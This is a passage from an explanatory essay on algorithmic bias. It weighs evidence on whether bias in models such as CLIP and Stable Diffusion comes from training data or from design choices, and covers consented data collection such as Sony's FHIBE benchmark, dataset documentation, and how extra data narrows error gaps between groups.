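R-squared is the fraction by which the line reduces the squared errors from guessing the average model bias for every category, which is the best guess without knowing anything about the data. It is 0 if the line doesn't help and 1 if every point lies on the line. For CLIP it was 0.57, 0.64 or 0.71, depending on which pictures represented women and men, and it was highest for pictures from LAION-400M itself. Similar patterns held across twelve versions of CLIP.

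Results for Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, were much the same. The researchers had two versions of it produce 100 images per category and counted the women. R-squared was 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for the other. This evidence is a little weaker because both versions were trained on parts of a larger collection, LAION-5B, and the researchers assumed that its contents were similar.

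Girrbach and colleagues conclude that the data linearly predicts 60–70% of the gender bias in these models. This figure is an R-squared, which measures how well the data predicts differences between categories, not how much of the bias the data causes. Suppose women make up 40%, 50% and 60% of the pictures of three occupations in the data, and 30%, 50% and 70% of the pictures that a model generates. A straight line fits these points perfectly, so R-squared is 1, even though the model has doubled every imbalance. R-squared would also be 1 if the model had halved every imbalance.

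The unexplained 30–40% can't all be attributed to the model. Some of it may come from the data in ways that a direct count misses. For example, "sailor" could pick up an association with men from other words that often appear with it. Some of it is probably noise, because 100 images give only a rough estimate of how often a model depicts women. Little of it comes from fitting a straight line, since allowing a curve raised R-squared by only one to three percentage points. The rest may be amplification by the model, but this experiment can't separate these explanations.

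The correlation is still good evidence that data shapes gender bias, because it has a clear mechanism. These versions of CLIP learned what "sailor" means from the captions in the collection, and their training pulls matching texts and images together. But Girrbach and colleagues did not train a model on altered data, which would have meant training CLIP from scratch, so we don't know how much of the bias a more balanced collection would remove.

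The results for race were inconclusive and didn't establish even a correlation, because too few of the categories appeared with people who weren't white. The audit shows that the dataset links Black and Middle Eastern people with crime words, but not that CLIP learned the link.

### Can model design cause bias?

In her 2021 essay *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”*, Sara Hooker criticises the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its data. Developers' many design decisions can make a model less accurate for some social groups than for others, even when those decisions appear to have nothing to do with social groups.

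Compressing a model, for example, can make it more biased. Developers compress models to run them on phones or to save money, either by deleting less important connections (pruning) or by storing numbers less precisely (quantisation). *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) tested both methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. It tried pruning between 30% and 99% of the connections, using 30 models per setting so that differences between training runs wouldn't distort the results. Overall accuracy changed little, but the additional errors fell disproportionately on images with features that were rare in the training data. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023), however, found that developers could remove more than 90% of a model's connections without adding much bias, although more extreme pruning did add some.

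Privacy protection can have a similar effect. Differential privacy is a guarantee that no single person's record can change a model very much. Developers usually provide it by capping how much the model can learn from each example and adding random noise. If the data includes only a few examples from a group, the cap and the noise can wipe out much of what the model would have learned about that group. Gupta (2023) cites research in which differential privacy made models' accuracy more unequal, to the disadvantage of racial minorities and rural communities.

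Hooker also discusses training length. Models tend to learn common patterns before rare ones, so a developer who stops once average accuracy levels off may stop too early for the model to learn the patterns in a small group's data. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* trained some models for as many as 100 passes through the data because longer training gave higher accuracy and less bias.

Compression, privacy protection and short training all do the most harm to groups that are already under-represented in the data. They show that a model's design affects how much harm an imbalance in the data does, though not that design can create bias by itself. Because data and design interact in this way, there is no good way to say how much of the bias comes from each, just as there is no good way to say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

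Hooker's 2021 essay also argues that developers can fix bias by resampling or reweighting data only if they know in advance which sensitive features are responsible and have complete labels for those features and all their proxies. *Bias in the Machine?* agrees, and adds that developers rarely have either the knowledge or the labels. This is a serious objection to rebalancing a dataset, but a weaker one to correcting a label. The repaired health algorithm still didn't use race, and nobody had to list the proxies for race, though the researchers did need to know patients' race to discover the problem.

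### Bias amplification

A model amplifies bias when the difference between groups is larger in its predictions than in its training data. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which studies software that grades the work of students learning English, defines amplification as

amplification = gap between groups in the predictions − gap between groups in the data

In the hiring example, the gap between men and women was 20 percentage points in suitability and 25 in shortlisting. If the firm's labels recorded suitability correctly, the model added 5 points to the gap, all through its errors about women. It wrongly rejected 12 women and wrongly shortlisted only 7, while its errors about men cancelled out, with 10 wrongly rejected and 10 wrongly shortlisted. The grading software amplifies bias in the same way when it gives undeserved high marks mostly to fluent students and denies deserved ones mostly to learners.

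A model can amplify bias even when it makes as few errors as possible. Suppose that 70% of the women in a set of hospital photographs are nurses and 30% are doctors. If a classifier can easily recognise women in new photographs but can't easily tell what their jobs are, it will make the fewest errors by labelling every woman a nurse. This raises the share of women shown as nurses from 70% in the original photographs to 100% in the classifier's labels. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which classifiers amplified bias mainly when a person's group was easier to recognise than the thing the classifier was meant to identify. Overconfident models amplified it more.

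*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that if police arrest Black people more readily, any model trained on rearrest records will be more biased than those records, because a model that maximises accuracy will give higher risk scores to people with traits that correlate with being Black. This claim is too broad, since a risk score that matches each group's average rearrest rate has the same average gap between groups as the records. The gap can grow, however, when a court uses a threshold to turn scores into decisions.

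Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) point out in *How I Met Your Bias* that many reports of bias amplification compare a model's images with employment statistics rather than with its training data. A model that depicts fewer female doctors than there are in reality may just be reproducing its training images. They also describe a study that compared Stable Diffusion with its training data. Much of the apparent amplification came from a mismatch between the detailed training captions and the short, gender-neutral test prompts, but some remained after the researchers accounted for this.

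The same problem affects some of the newest evidence about other generative models. *Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared ten models with three datasets, including American surveys of health and drug use. The models exaggerated 15–44% of the group effects measured and shrank or reversed the rest. One model, Gemma 3 27B, associated minorities with higher marijuana use than the majority, even after adjustment for social and economic factors, while the survey showed the opposite. This is good evidence that models don't simply reproduce the facts about society, but weaker evidence about whether they reproduce their training text, which may well contain the stereotype.

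*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that language models typically exaggerate the biases in their training data and also develop new ones, such as a preference for text written by language models over text written by people. That preference is unlikely to come from human writing, but it isn't a bias against a social group. The claim about exaggeration is also hard to verify for commercial models, since outsiders can seldom examine the training data.

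Roos and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that data doesn't settle how biased a model will be, because they kept the trained model fixed. They studied diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until an image appears. Users can choose the number of steps and how strictly the image should follow the prompt. They trained these models on datasets with known imbalances, including a collection of faces in which nearly all the young people are women and nearly all the old people are men. The models produced less bias than the dataset contained when they followed the prompt loosely and used few steps, and more when they followed it strictly. Strict settings pull images towards the average for a category, which for young people in this dataset is a woman.

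Roos and colleagues also had Stable Diffusion generate portraits of a lawyer. Depending on the number of steps, between 94.9% and 98.7% of the lawyers were men, so the share of women varied from about 5% to about 1%. This shows that the bias depends on the settings. It doesn't show that the model amplified the bias, because they had no reliable figure for lawyers in the training data.

Developers therefore can't choose a model's level of bias just by choosing a dataset. Biderman and colleagues consider someone who wants an image generator to depict women in each profession as often as they appear in American employment statistics. Giving the training data the same proportions isn't enough, and they know of no training method that achieves this. They also complain that most fairness research measures bias in finished models and can't be used to predict which changes to the data would produce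 the desired result.

### Do models preserve society's biases?

People who blame data usually assume that bias passes from society into data, and from data into models. Kino Zhao (2026) questions this assumption in *Is algorithmic bias a data problem?* Philosophers who study data largely reject the idea that it has essential features that every analysis preserves. They hold that what a dataset shows depends on how people prepare it and what they use it to find out. But much writing on algorithmic bias treats social bias as a feature that survives almost anything, even deliberate attempts to remove it. Zhao argues that these positions are in tension.

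The health algorithm supports Zhao's view. The same insurance claims produced a top group that was 14.1% Black or 26.7% Black, depending on which outcome the model predicted, so the claims alone didn't determine the size of the bias. The experiments with diffusion models also support this view, because changing the settings after training changed the bias.

However, a bias can be very hard to remove even if it isn't an essential feature of the data. In the New South Wales reoffending study, for example, deleting the column for Indigenous status didn't remove the difference between groups. A pattern that appears in many parts of a dataset will survive most ways of analysing it. Gender associations also followed the data closely across the twelve versions of CLIP. The philosophy of data doesn't rule out such regularities. Zhao has a strong case against the claim that models must preserve bias,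 but a much weaker one against the claim that they often do.

The challenge also helps in thinking about the step from society to data. LAION-400M contains pictures that people chose to take, publish and caption, minus those its creators filtered out because the captions didn't seem to match, so it isn't a representative sample of social life. Pictures of Middle Eastern people may have crime words in their captions so often because of which events foreign news agencies photograph. A model could therefore reproduce those captions exactly and still misrepresent society.

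### What "bias comes from data" can mean

Compression, privacy protection and the settings of an image generator can all change how biased a model's results are while the training data stays the same. The strongest form of the claim that bias comes from data, which is that a model adds none of its own, is therefore false.

A more modest claim is that a model's associations largely follow those in its training data. The LAION-400M audit supports this for gender in CLIP and, less directly, in Stable Diffusion, but not for race. It also doesn't estimate what percentage of the bias comes from the data.

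For anyone deciding what to fix, the most useful claim is the causal one, that changing the data would change the bias. The health algorithm is strong evidence for this, because the researchers changed the label, kept everything else the same and removed most of the measured bias. But that is one kind of data change in one kind of system, and relabelling patients is very different from rebalancing hundreds of millions of captioned photographs. Yann LeCun's remark that an image-sharpening tool trained in Senegal would make everyone look African is also a causal claim. It is very plausible, but confirming it would require retraining the tool on the new pictures, since a correlation between captions and a finished model isn't enough.

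## How can data be collected fairly and with consent?

Relabelling patients in the health algorithm worked because the hospital already held their diagnoses. Often nobody has the data a developer needs, so someone has to collect it. One of the best-documented attempts to do this fairly is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony AI released in November 2025. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) set out to follow the advice that ethicists had been giving for years, and they reported what it cost and what went wrong. FHIBE is a benchmark for testing models, and Sony forbids almost all training on it. But someone collecting a training set would go through the same steps and meet most of the same problems.

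### Choosing the task and the people

A team should first write down what the system is for and whom it will serve. This helps prevent label bias, because a team that has stated its goal is more likely to notice when a label such as cost measures something else. It also helps with representation bias, because the team needs to know who should be in a dataset before it can identify who is missing. The precaution fails if a customer later uses the system on a different population.

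The team must then decide whether to collect the data at all. Sony left children out of FHIBE. In AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), Xiang, who led the project, says that including them would have made the dataset more useful and diverse but raised difficult questions about their privacy and rights. As a result, developers can't use FHIBE to find errors in how models handle images of children. Xiang and colleagues also point out that developers without suitable data may use images taken without consent, or not check for bias at all.

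Quotas set a target for each group so that small groups don't end up with only a few examples. Sony wanted roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) reports that it missed this target, with too many young people and people of African and Asian ancestry, and too few older people. Quotas also become impractical as the categories multiply. With skin tone and finer divisions of ancestry added, FHIBE contains 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each, and some have only one image, which is too few to estimate an error rate.

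Equal quotas also place a greater burden on small groups. To get data from 10,000 people in a population of 10 million and 10,000 in a population of 1 million, a collector needs 0.1% of the first group and 1% of the second, so a member of the smaller group is ten times as likely to have to provide data.

Recruitment determines who can take part. Sony hired companies that recruit people online, and 44.7% of the images came from Africa, compared with an estimated 1.7–3% in three well-known collections gathered without consent. But only 0.3% came from low-income countries. Participants had to pass a short English test, and they couldn't live in mainland China or in California, Illinois, Texas or Washington. Sony probably excluded the four states because their laws on biometric or personal data increase a collector's legal risk. Those laws may therefore have kept the people they protect from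 being included in a fairness test.

### Consent and pay

Consent mainly protects the people in a dataset, and it doesn't make a model less biased. It can even add bias, because people who distrust technology companies are more likely to refuse.

Sony told participants that it would publish their pictures and that strangers might misuse them, for example to make deepfakes. It barred recruiters from offering rewards for referrals or helping people sign up, so that participants wouldn't feel pressured. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony then replaces their images and emails everyone who downloaded the dataset, telling them to delete the old version. Sony can't undo research or software already produced from the images. This limitation matters less for a benchmark than it would for a training set, because a trained model keeps what it learned from a picture after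 the picture is deleted.

Sony required its recruiters to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to people in the photographs was 12 times that. Fair pay should bring in people who can't afford to volunteer, but it also attracts fraud. Recruiters offered more for people who were hard to find, such as older people, which gave others a reason to submit photographs of strangers. Sony removed 3,848 suspicious images, which were more likely than the rest to show older people, people with lighter skin, and people with ancestry from Europe, the Americas or Oceania. Some of the extra pay meant to help fill the quota for older people therefore bought images Sony couldn't use. Sony then searched the web for a random 400 of the remaining participants and found pictures of 14. It removed their images too, although a person's own photograph can be online for innocent reasons.

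### Self-description and labels

The audit of LAION-400M had to guess people's gender and race from pictures. Sony asked participants to describe themselves, so developers who compare error rates between groups are less likely to put people in the wrong group. It asked for pronouns and ancestry rather than gender and race, partly because pronouns are less private. Participants could choose whether to disclose a disability or pregnancy, and Sony published only totals for that information.

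Self-description has a drawback for research on discrimination, because discrimination often depends on how other people see someone. A researcher studying whether captions link people who look Middle Eastern with crime needs to know who looks Middle Eastern to others, even if those people would describe themselves differently.

For other labels, a collector has to rely on annotators, who label data as paid workers or volunteers. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) collected 45,000 labels from nearly 1,500 annotators across four language tasks and found that their backgrounds affected their answers. On the more subjective tasks, these differences were reasonable disagreements, not mistakes. A majority vote hides them. Suppose ten people rate a joke about disability, and the only two disabled raters find it offensive. The majority label is "harmless", and a model trained on it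 learns the view of the other eight. Keeping all ten answers preserves the disagreement, though the developer still has to decide whose view the model should follow. FHIBE includes each annotator's answers separately, along with any personal details the annotators chose to share.

### Datasheets and data statements

In electronics, every component comes with a datasheet that gives its characteristics and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the same for data. It contains several dozen questions in seven groups, and the table paraphrases one or two from each group.

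| Group | Examples of questions | Problem an answer could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did someone create the dataset, and who paid? | The data suits a different task |
| Composition | Is it a representative sample of a larger set? | Some groups are missing |
| Collection | Did people consent, and can they withdraw? | People don't know they are in it |
| Processing and labelling | What did the creators remove or change? Did they keep the raw data? | Cleaning removed one group's records |
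| Uses | Which tasks is it unsuitable for? | Someone may reuse it where it would cause harm |
| Distribution | What licences and restrictions apply? | Users may lack permission |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors, and how do they tell users? | Old mistakes stay in circulation |

Gebru and colleagues want creators to read the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans. They also want creators to think about the answers, so they oppose automating them. An early version had a separate section on law and ethics, but product teams at two technology companies tended to avoid it, so the researchers moved its questions into the other sections.

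Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for collections of text and speech. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) explains that these statements cover why the creators chose the material, which variety of a language it contains, who wrote or spoke it, who labelled it, and its genre and topic. A developer could learn from a data statement that a collection of "English" comes entirely from American newspapers. Data statements are less useful for scraped text, because the people who collect it seldom know who wrote it. *The ComMA Dataset V0.2* (2021), a collection of social media posts labelled for aggression and bias, has a data statement in which its creators say they can't identify anything about the writers except the language they used.

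Documentation can also be wrong. Hutiri and Hoag say that FHIBE's participants reported their gender identity and biological sex, but Xiang told AIhub that the team collected neither. Gebru and colleagues did not intend datasheets as proof of what a dataset contains.

### Do people use them, and do they help?

Many datasets have no documentation. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models and data, as of March 2023. Only 30.9% had any text in their "dataset card", the site's version of a datasheet, though those datasets accounted for 95% of downloads. In the cards of the 100 most downloaded datasets, only 2.1% of the text was about social impact, bias and other limitations.

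Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, checked 100 popular datasets on four sites. Of the 38 that contained data about people, only two had any information about consent. They read only the pages where users download the data, so some of the missing details may have been in research papers. Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025), in *TEDI*, included papers and websites in their review of 114 datasets containing human voices. They counted consent as covered if the documentation met any of nine criteria, such as mentioning that participants had agreed. Even by this generous standard, scraped datasets and those derived from other collections had almost nothing on consent or privacy.

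Documentation shows few signs of improvement. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) still describes it as often inconsistent and incomplete, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* urges organisations to register no training dataset without a datasheet.

There is little evidence on whether datasheets help. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) asked engineers to think aloud as they worked with an unfamiliar collection of face images. Those who had a datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier and more often. Heger, Marquis and colleagues, in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, had 14 practitioners at one large technology company answer the datasheet questions about their own data. The practitioners thought documentation was useful but didn't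 connect the questions with the harms their data might cause.

These results are compatible because Boyd's engineers read a finished datasheet, while Heger's practitioners had to write one, and it may be easier to spot problems in someone else's data. Heger and colleagues also used the datasheet questions as an exercise, without the usual guidance on when to answer them, and they warn against treating the study as a test of datasheets. Both studies examined what practitioners notice, and neither measured whether a finished model was less biased.

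Health researchers have developed their own standard, called STANDING Together, with contributions from more than 350 people from 58 countries. Of these, 194 took part in a Delphi process, in which experts vote on proposals over several rounds. They began with 32 draft items and voted in three online rounds and a meeting, according to EASE's *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2025). HTN's *Research study involving 350 experts from 58 countries offers recommendations* (2025) reports that they ended with 29 recommendations, 18 of which concern documentation.

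The recommendations cover openness about who is in a health dataset and what its limitations are, as well as how developers should use the data. This is valuable in medicine because hospital records leave out people who can't get care. However, expert consensus doesn't show that following the recommendations makes medical AI fairer.

### What FHIBE revealed about existing models

Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE to test models on eight tasks, such as finding faces and checking whether two photographs show the same person. The models tended to do best on people under 30, people with lighter skin and people of Asian ancestry, and worst on people over 50, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry. There were exceptions, as one face detector did worst on a group of men with African ancestry and another on a group of men with European ancestry. FHIBE records pronouns, so "men" here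 means people who use "he".

FHIBE's detailed labels also helped explain some of the gaps. Three models that compare faces were less accurate for women, and Xiang and colleagues traced this to women's more varied hairstyles. They suggest that a developer could make such a model handle different hairstyles better instead of gathering more pictures of women.

Two tests can differ on which group a model is less accurate for. Programs that detect people were more accurate for darker-skinned people on FHIBE, but more accurate for lighter-skinned people on FACET, another test collection. One of these programs showed no significant difference by skin tone on FHIBE images that showed most of the body. The conflicting results may therefore have more to do with people's poses than with their skin tone.

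The researchers also tested two general models. CLIP was much more likely to give a gender-neutral label to men (69%) than to women (38%), as if men were the default. BLIP-2, which answers questions about pictures, sometimes replied "drug dealer" or "prostitute" when asked about a person's occupation. It gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry when asked what crime someone had committed. Both models are several years old, so we can infer little about the newest ones from these results.

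Photographs that people agree to submit are less varied than those on the web. FHIBE, which was collected with consent, scored 69.6 on a measure of visual diversity. Two earlier collections gathered with consent scored 29 and 42, while three gathered without it scored between 86 and 151. Many models did better on FHIBE than on scraped test images, so testing on FHIBE may understate how often they fail in ordinary use.

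The ban on training exempts methods of detecting or reducing bias. Xiang told AIhub that the team didn't want anyone using the demographic labels to build programs that classify people by race or gender. FHIBE can therefore expose a gap between groups, but it provides no evidence that training on consented images would close it.

### Māori speech and community control

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, wanted to transcribe its archive of native speakers. Transcribing by hand was slow and expensive, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*, so the broadcaster worked with a local technology company, Dragonfly Data Science, to automate the process. Speech-recognition software learns a language from recordings matched with text, and few of these existed in te reo Māori, the Māori language. *Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020) describes how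 Te Hiku collected more than 300 hours of such recordings in ten days and built the first speech recogniser for the language.

Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that the system is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% accurate for speech that mixes Māori and English. This is good evidence that a community can build a useful tool from a fairly small, consented dataset. These figures don't measure bias, which would require comparing accuracy across groups, such as speakers of different dialects. A corpus gathered by a broadcaster in one region could easily favour that region's speech.

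The project also comes close to what the Good Data framework means by community control. According to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, everyone who contributes recordings keeps ownership of them. The licence, named after *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship), forbids using the tools for discrimination or surveillance. Telkom University reports that Te Taka Keegan, a researcher on another Māori project, was discussing going further by giving control of a synthetic voice to the three tribes of the woman whose voice it reproduces, instead of releasing it publicly. A company donated a year of hosting and computing power for that model, after which the guardians will need another donor or their own money.

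Te Hiku probably collected recordings quickly in part because it had built trust over decades of broadcasting. A company without that trust might offer the same terms and get far fewer recordings.

### When inclusion causes harm

In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of labels for about a million photographs, meant to make face recognition fairer. The photographs came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where users had published them under Creative Commons licences that allow reuse. That March, NBC News reported that IBM hadn't told the photographers or the people in the pictures that it was using them. Photographers who wanted their pictures removed had to send IBM links to them, but IBM hadn't published a list of the pictures it had used.

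A Creative Commons licence gives a photographer's permission to copy a picture, but Xiang and colleagues say that many dataset developers wrongly treat it as the subject's permission to measure their face. They compared FHIBE with 27 collections used to test fairness and found that most came from the web and that creators had withdrawn seven of them.

IBM's subjects might have objected even if IBM had asked for their consent, because better coverage of a minority can make its members easier to track. Xiang and colleagues raise a similar concern about the "hypervisibility" of some marginalised groups, which is one reason they would rather address hairstyles than collect more faces.

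The objection is weak for systems that people choose to use, since someone unlocking a phone wants it to recognise them. The objection is much stronger when police search a crowd for a face. Greater accuracy would spare some innocent people from wrongful stops, but it would also help an abusive government find a protester.

Inaccurate face recognition protects minorities poorly, though, because a system that confuses members of a minority is still used to watch them, and police may also detain the wrong person. The surveillance objection is therefore a better argument for restricting face recognition than for leaving its data unbalanced. Someone who expects those restrictions to fail could still reasonably refuse to contribute data, since an accurate system is easier to sell and people will rely on it more.

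Data collectors can restrict how others use their data. Te Hiku's licence does this, and Sony forbids using FHIBE to evaluate tools for law enforcement. These terms bind only the people who accept them. Anyone, including companies that supply the police, can still read the published finding that varied hairstyles cause errors in face recognition.

### Can consented data supply large models?

Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images, or $10.75 each. It rejected nearly two-thirds of them, so the cost per published image was about $30. Quality checks, legal advice and a data platform cost another $450,000, which raised the cost per published image to about $74, not counting the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. Pictures without people can be much cheaper. Xiang and colleagues cite the GeoDE project, which paid $1.08 per image, excluding researchers' time.

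LAION-400M contains at least 107.5 million images with people in them. Replacing those at $10.75 each would cost about $1.2 billion, even if the collector rejected none. The largest AI companies could afford that, but a university couldn't. Recruiting enough people may be harder than raising the money, because at FHIBE's rate of about five images per person, the project would need some 20 million participants. Web scraping avoids both problems because scrapers don't pay the people in the images or ask for their consent. Later projects could reuse Sony's methods and spend less, but Xiang and colleagues say that collecting data ethically at the scale needed for training will take more research.

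Speech data is more encouraging. Hutiri and colleagues found that speech datasets of more than 1,000 hours are mostly scraped, but volunteers recorded all of Common Voice, which has over 30,000 hours in many languages. VoxPopuli, another collection they discuss, is still far larger, at 400,000 hours.

Volunteers can also supply data for post-training, the later stages of training that shape how a language model answers. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where unpaid visitors compare chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The site had attracted more than 300,000 visitors by February 2026. They don't need an account, which makes it easy to take part but hard to know whose preferences the votes represent.

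Developers can therefore already use consented data for fairness tests, single-language speech recognition, and some fine-tuning and post-training. None of these projects comes close to replacing the web as a source of pre-training data. Xiang told AIhub that she hopes researchers will learn to train good models on less data while ethical collection gets cheaper, so that the two might "meet in the middle". Until then, developers who add consented data to a large model will usually start with one already trained on scraped data.

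## When does more data close the gap between groups?

Collecting data about people is expensive, and more of it doesn't always help the group that a model serves badly. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, explain why by splitting a model's error on each group into noise, bias and variance. More examples can be expected to reduce only the variance.

### Noise, bias and variance

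Models of the same kind, each trained on a new random sample of the same size, will differ in their predictions for some people. The typical prediction for a person is the one that most of the models make.

Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the information available. If two applicants have identical CVs and only one is good at the job, no model that uses only CVs can be right about both. Bias, in the statistical sense used here, is the error that arises when the typical prediction differs from the best possible one, often because the model is too simple. Variance is the error that arises when individual models differ from the typical prediction because of chance differences in their training samples.

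With N, B and V for the three parts and 0 and 1 for the two groups,

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

For yes-or-no predictions, the noise and variance terms are weighted, because when the typical prediction is wrong, a model that differs from it is right. Each part has its own remedy, and the table shows how these apply to the hiring example.

| What differs between groups | How it could happen | Remedy |
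|---|---|---|
| Bias | A simple formula fits men's careers but not women's, which more often include breaks | A more flexible model |
| Variance | The data has too few women to learn from reliably | More examples of women |
| Noise | The application form reveals less about women's abilities than about men's | Better variables, such as a work sample |

Chen and colleagues' Proposition 1 concerns noise. If noise differs between two groups, no model can have an expected gap of zero unless it gets additional information or has more bias or variance than the best possible predictor. The proof takes one line. A gap of zero requires

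N₁ − N₀ = (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)

and the best possible predictor has no bias or variance, so the right-hand side is zero while the left is not. A developer who can't measure anything new can therefore equalise the errors only by predicting less well than the data allows, usually for the better-served group. This is levelling down.

### A worked example

Suppose a group's error is a floor plus 1/√n, where n is the number of examples from that group. Group A has a floor of 0.05 and group B a floor of 0.08.

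| Examples from A | Examples from B | A's error | B's error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.060 | 0.112 | 0.052 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.053 | 0.112 | 0.058 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.060 | 0.090 | 0.030 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.030 |

In the second row, enlarging the dataset with whatever is easiest to get improves average accuracy but widens the gap. Giving B as many examples as A cuts the gap to 0.03, the difference between the two groups' error floors. Collecting more data for B alone would narrow it a little further, but B's error cannot fall below its floor of 0.08. If the floors consist of noise, closing the rest of the gap requires better measurement.

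### Income, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues tested their approach on three datasets. The first, from the US census, records whether 32,561 people earned more than $50,000 a year. A model built from many decision trees missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men, though the women's figure had a margin of error of 6.4 points. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap between the women's and men's miss rates by 40%.

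Other differences would remain. The model wrongly predicted a high income for 11.1% of lower-earning men and 3.3% of lower-earning women, and Chen and colleagues estimated that unlimited data would still leave a gap of about 8 percentage points. By one estimate, the noise was 10–19% for men and only 4–7% for women, so the available variables probably explain women's incomes better overall. Among managers and executives, however, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest recording managers' jobs in more detail.

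The second test used clinical notes to predict which of 25,879 intensive care patients would die in hospital. Some differences between ethnic groups shrank as the training set grew. But among patients whose notes concerned cancer, error rates ranged from 12% for Hispanic patients to 30% for those recorded as "Other". Chen and colleagues estimated that more notes wouldn't help, and they recommend adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories.

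In the third test, a model predicted star ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews, of which only 18% were about books by women. Its mean squared error was 0.358 for women's books and 0.224 for men's. Curves fitted to the results suggested that both errors would fall to about 0.001 with unlimited data, so Chen and colleagues think that more reviews of women's books might eliminate the gap. Errors that low are hard to believe, because the model would have to predict ratings to within a few hundredths of a star, and people who write similar reviews often give different ratings.

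A more direct test gives better evidence that the extra reviews would help. Chen and colleagues kept 1,939 reviews of men's books and gradually added reviews of women's books until the numbers matched. The error for women's books fell far below the error for men's, so the added data clearly helped but did not make the errors equal.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial programs from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They built a more balanced test collection from photographs of African and European members of parliament, because the standard collections included so few darker-skinned women. Each program misclassified the gender of at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but at least a fifth of darker-skinned women.

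The companies released new versions within seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested these versions on the same photographs, along with programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | First audit | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
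| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

Overall error at the three named companies fell by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so they didn't close the gap by making their programs worse for the groups already served best. The contrast with Amazon and Kairos suggests that public criticism prompted the improvement. But nobody had measured those two companies' programs before, so they may have been improving as well.

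What the three companies changed is less clear. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) says that the companies selectively collected more data. But the auditors could only submit photographs and read the programs' answers, so they couldn't separate the effect of new data from that of a new model or a different threshold. The companies also knew which test they had failed and could have adjusted their programs to pass it. The audits are therefore good evidence that companies can reduce such a gap quickly, but weak evidence that new data alone reduced it.

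Guessing someone's gender is also a different task from recognising who they are. In the FHIBE tests of 2025, three models that compare faces were still less accurate for women. Neither those tests nor the old audits show how accurate the face-recognition products now on sale are for each group.

### How many examples should each group supply?

A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between groups. Rolf and colleagues model the error for group g as

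error = σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

where n_g is the number of examples from the group, n is the number from all groups together, and δ is the floor. The other values depend on the task and the group. If σ is large, the group needs its own examples. If τ is large, anyone's examples help.

When σ and p are the same for every group, the lowest average error comes from giving each group a share of the dataset proportional to

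(share of the population)^(1/(p + 1))

With p = 1/2, as in the worked example, a group that makes up 10% of the population should supply about 19% of the data. Small groups should supply more than their population share even if the developer cares only about average accuracy, because the first few hundred examples from a group reduce error more than the same number added to an already large sample. The formula isn't designed to equalise errors between groups, so a developer with that goal may need a different split.

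Rolf and colleagues varied each group's share of the data in five datasets while keeping the total size fixed. Average error barely changed over a wide range of splits, but the errors for individual groups often changed considerably. A developer can therefore often help one group without raising average error much. In a set of animal and vehicle pictures, a group's error depended almost entirely on the number of examples from that group, whereas in a set of book reviews the total number of examples mattered more.

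### Data from somewhere else

These calculations assume that new examples come from the same population as the old ones. But a hospital that has used all its own records usually has to get more from other hospitals, whose patients and practices differ.

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) trained models to predict deaths in intensive care at 12 American hospitals. They measured AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Adding one hospital's records to the training data raised AUC by 0.08 at a second hospital but lowered it by 0.01 at a third.

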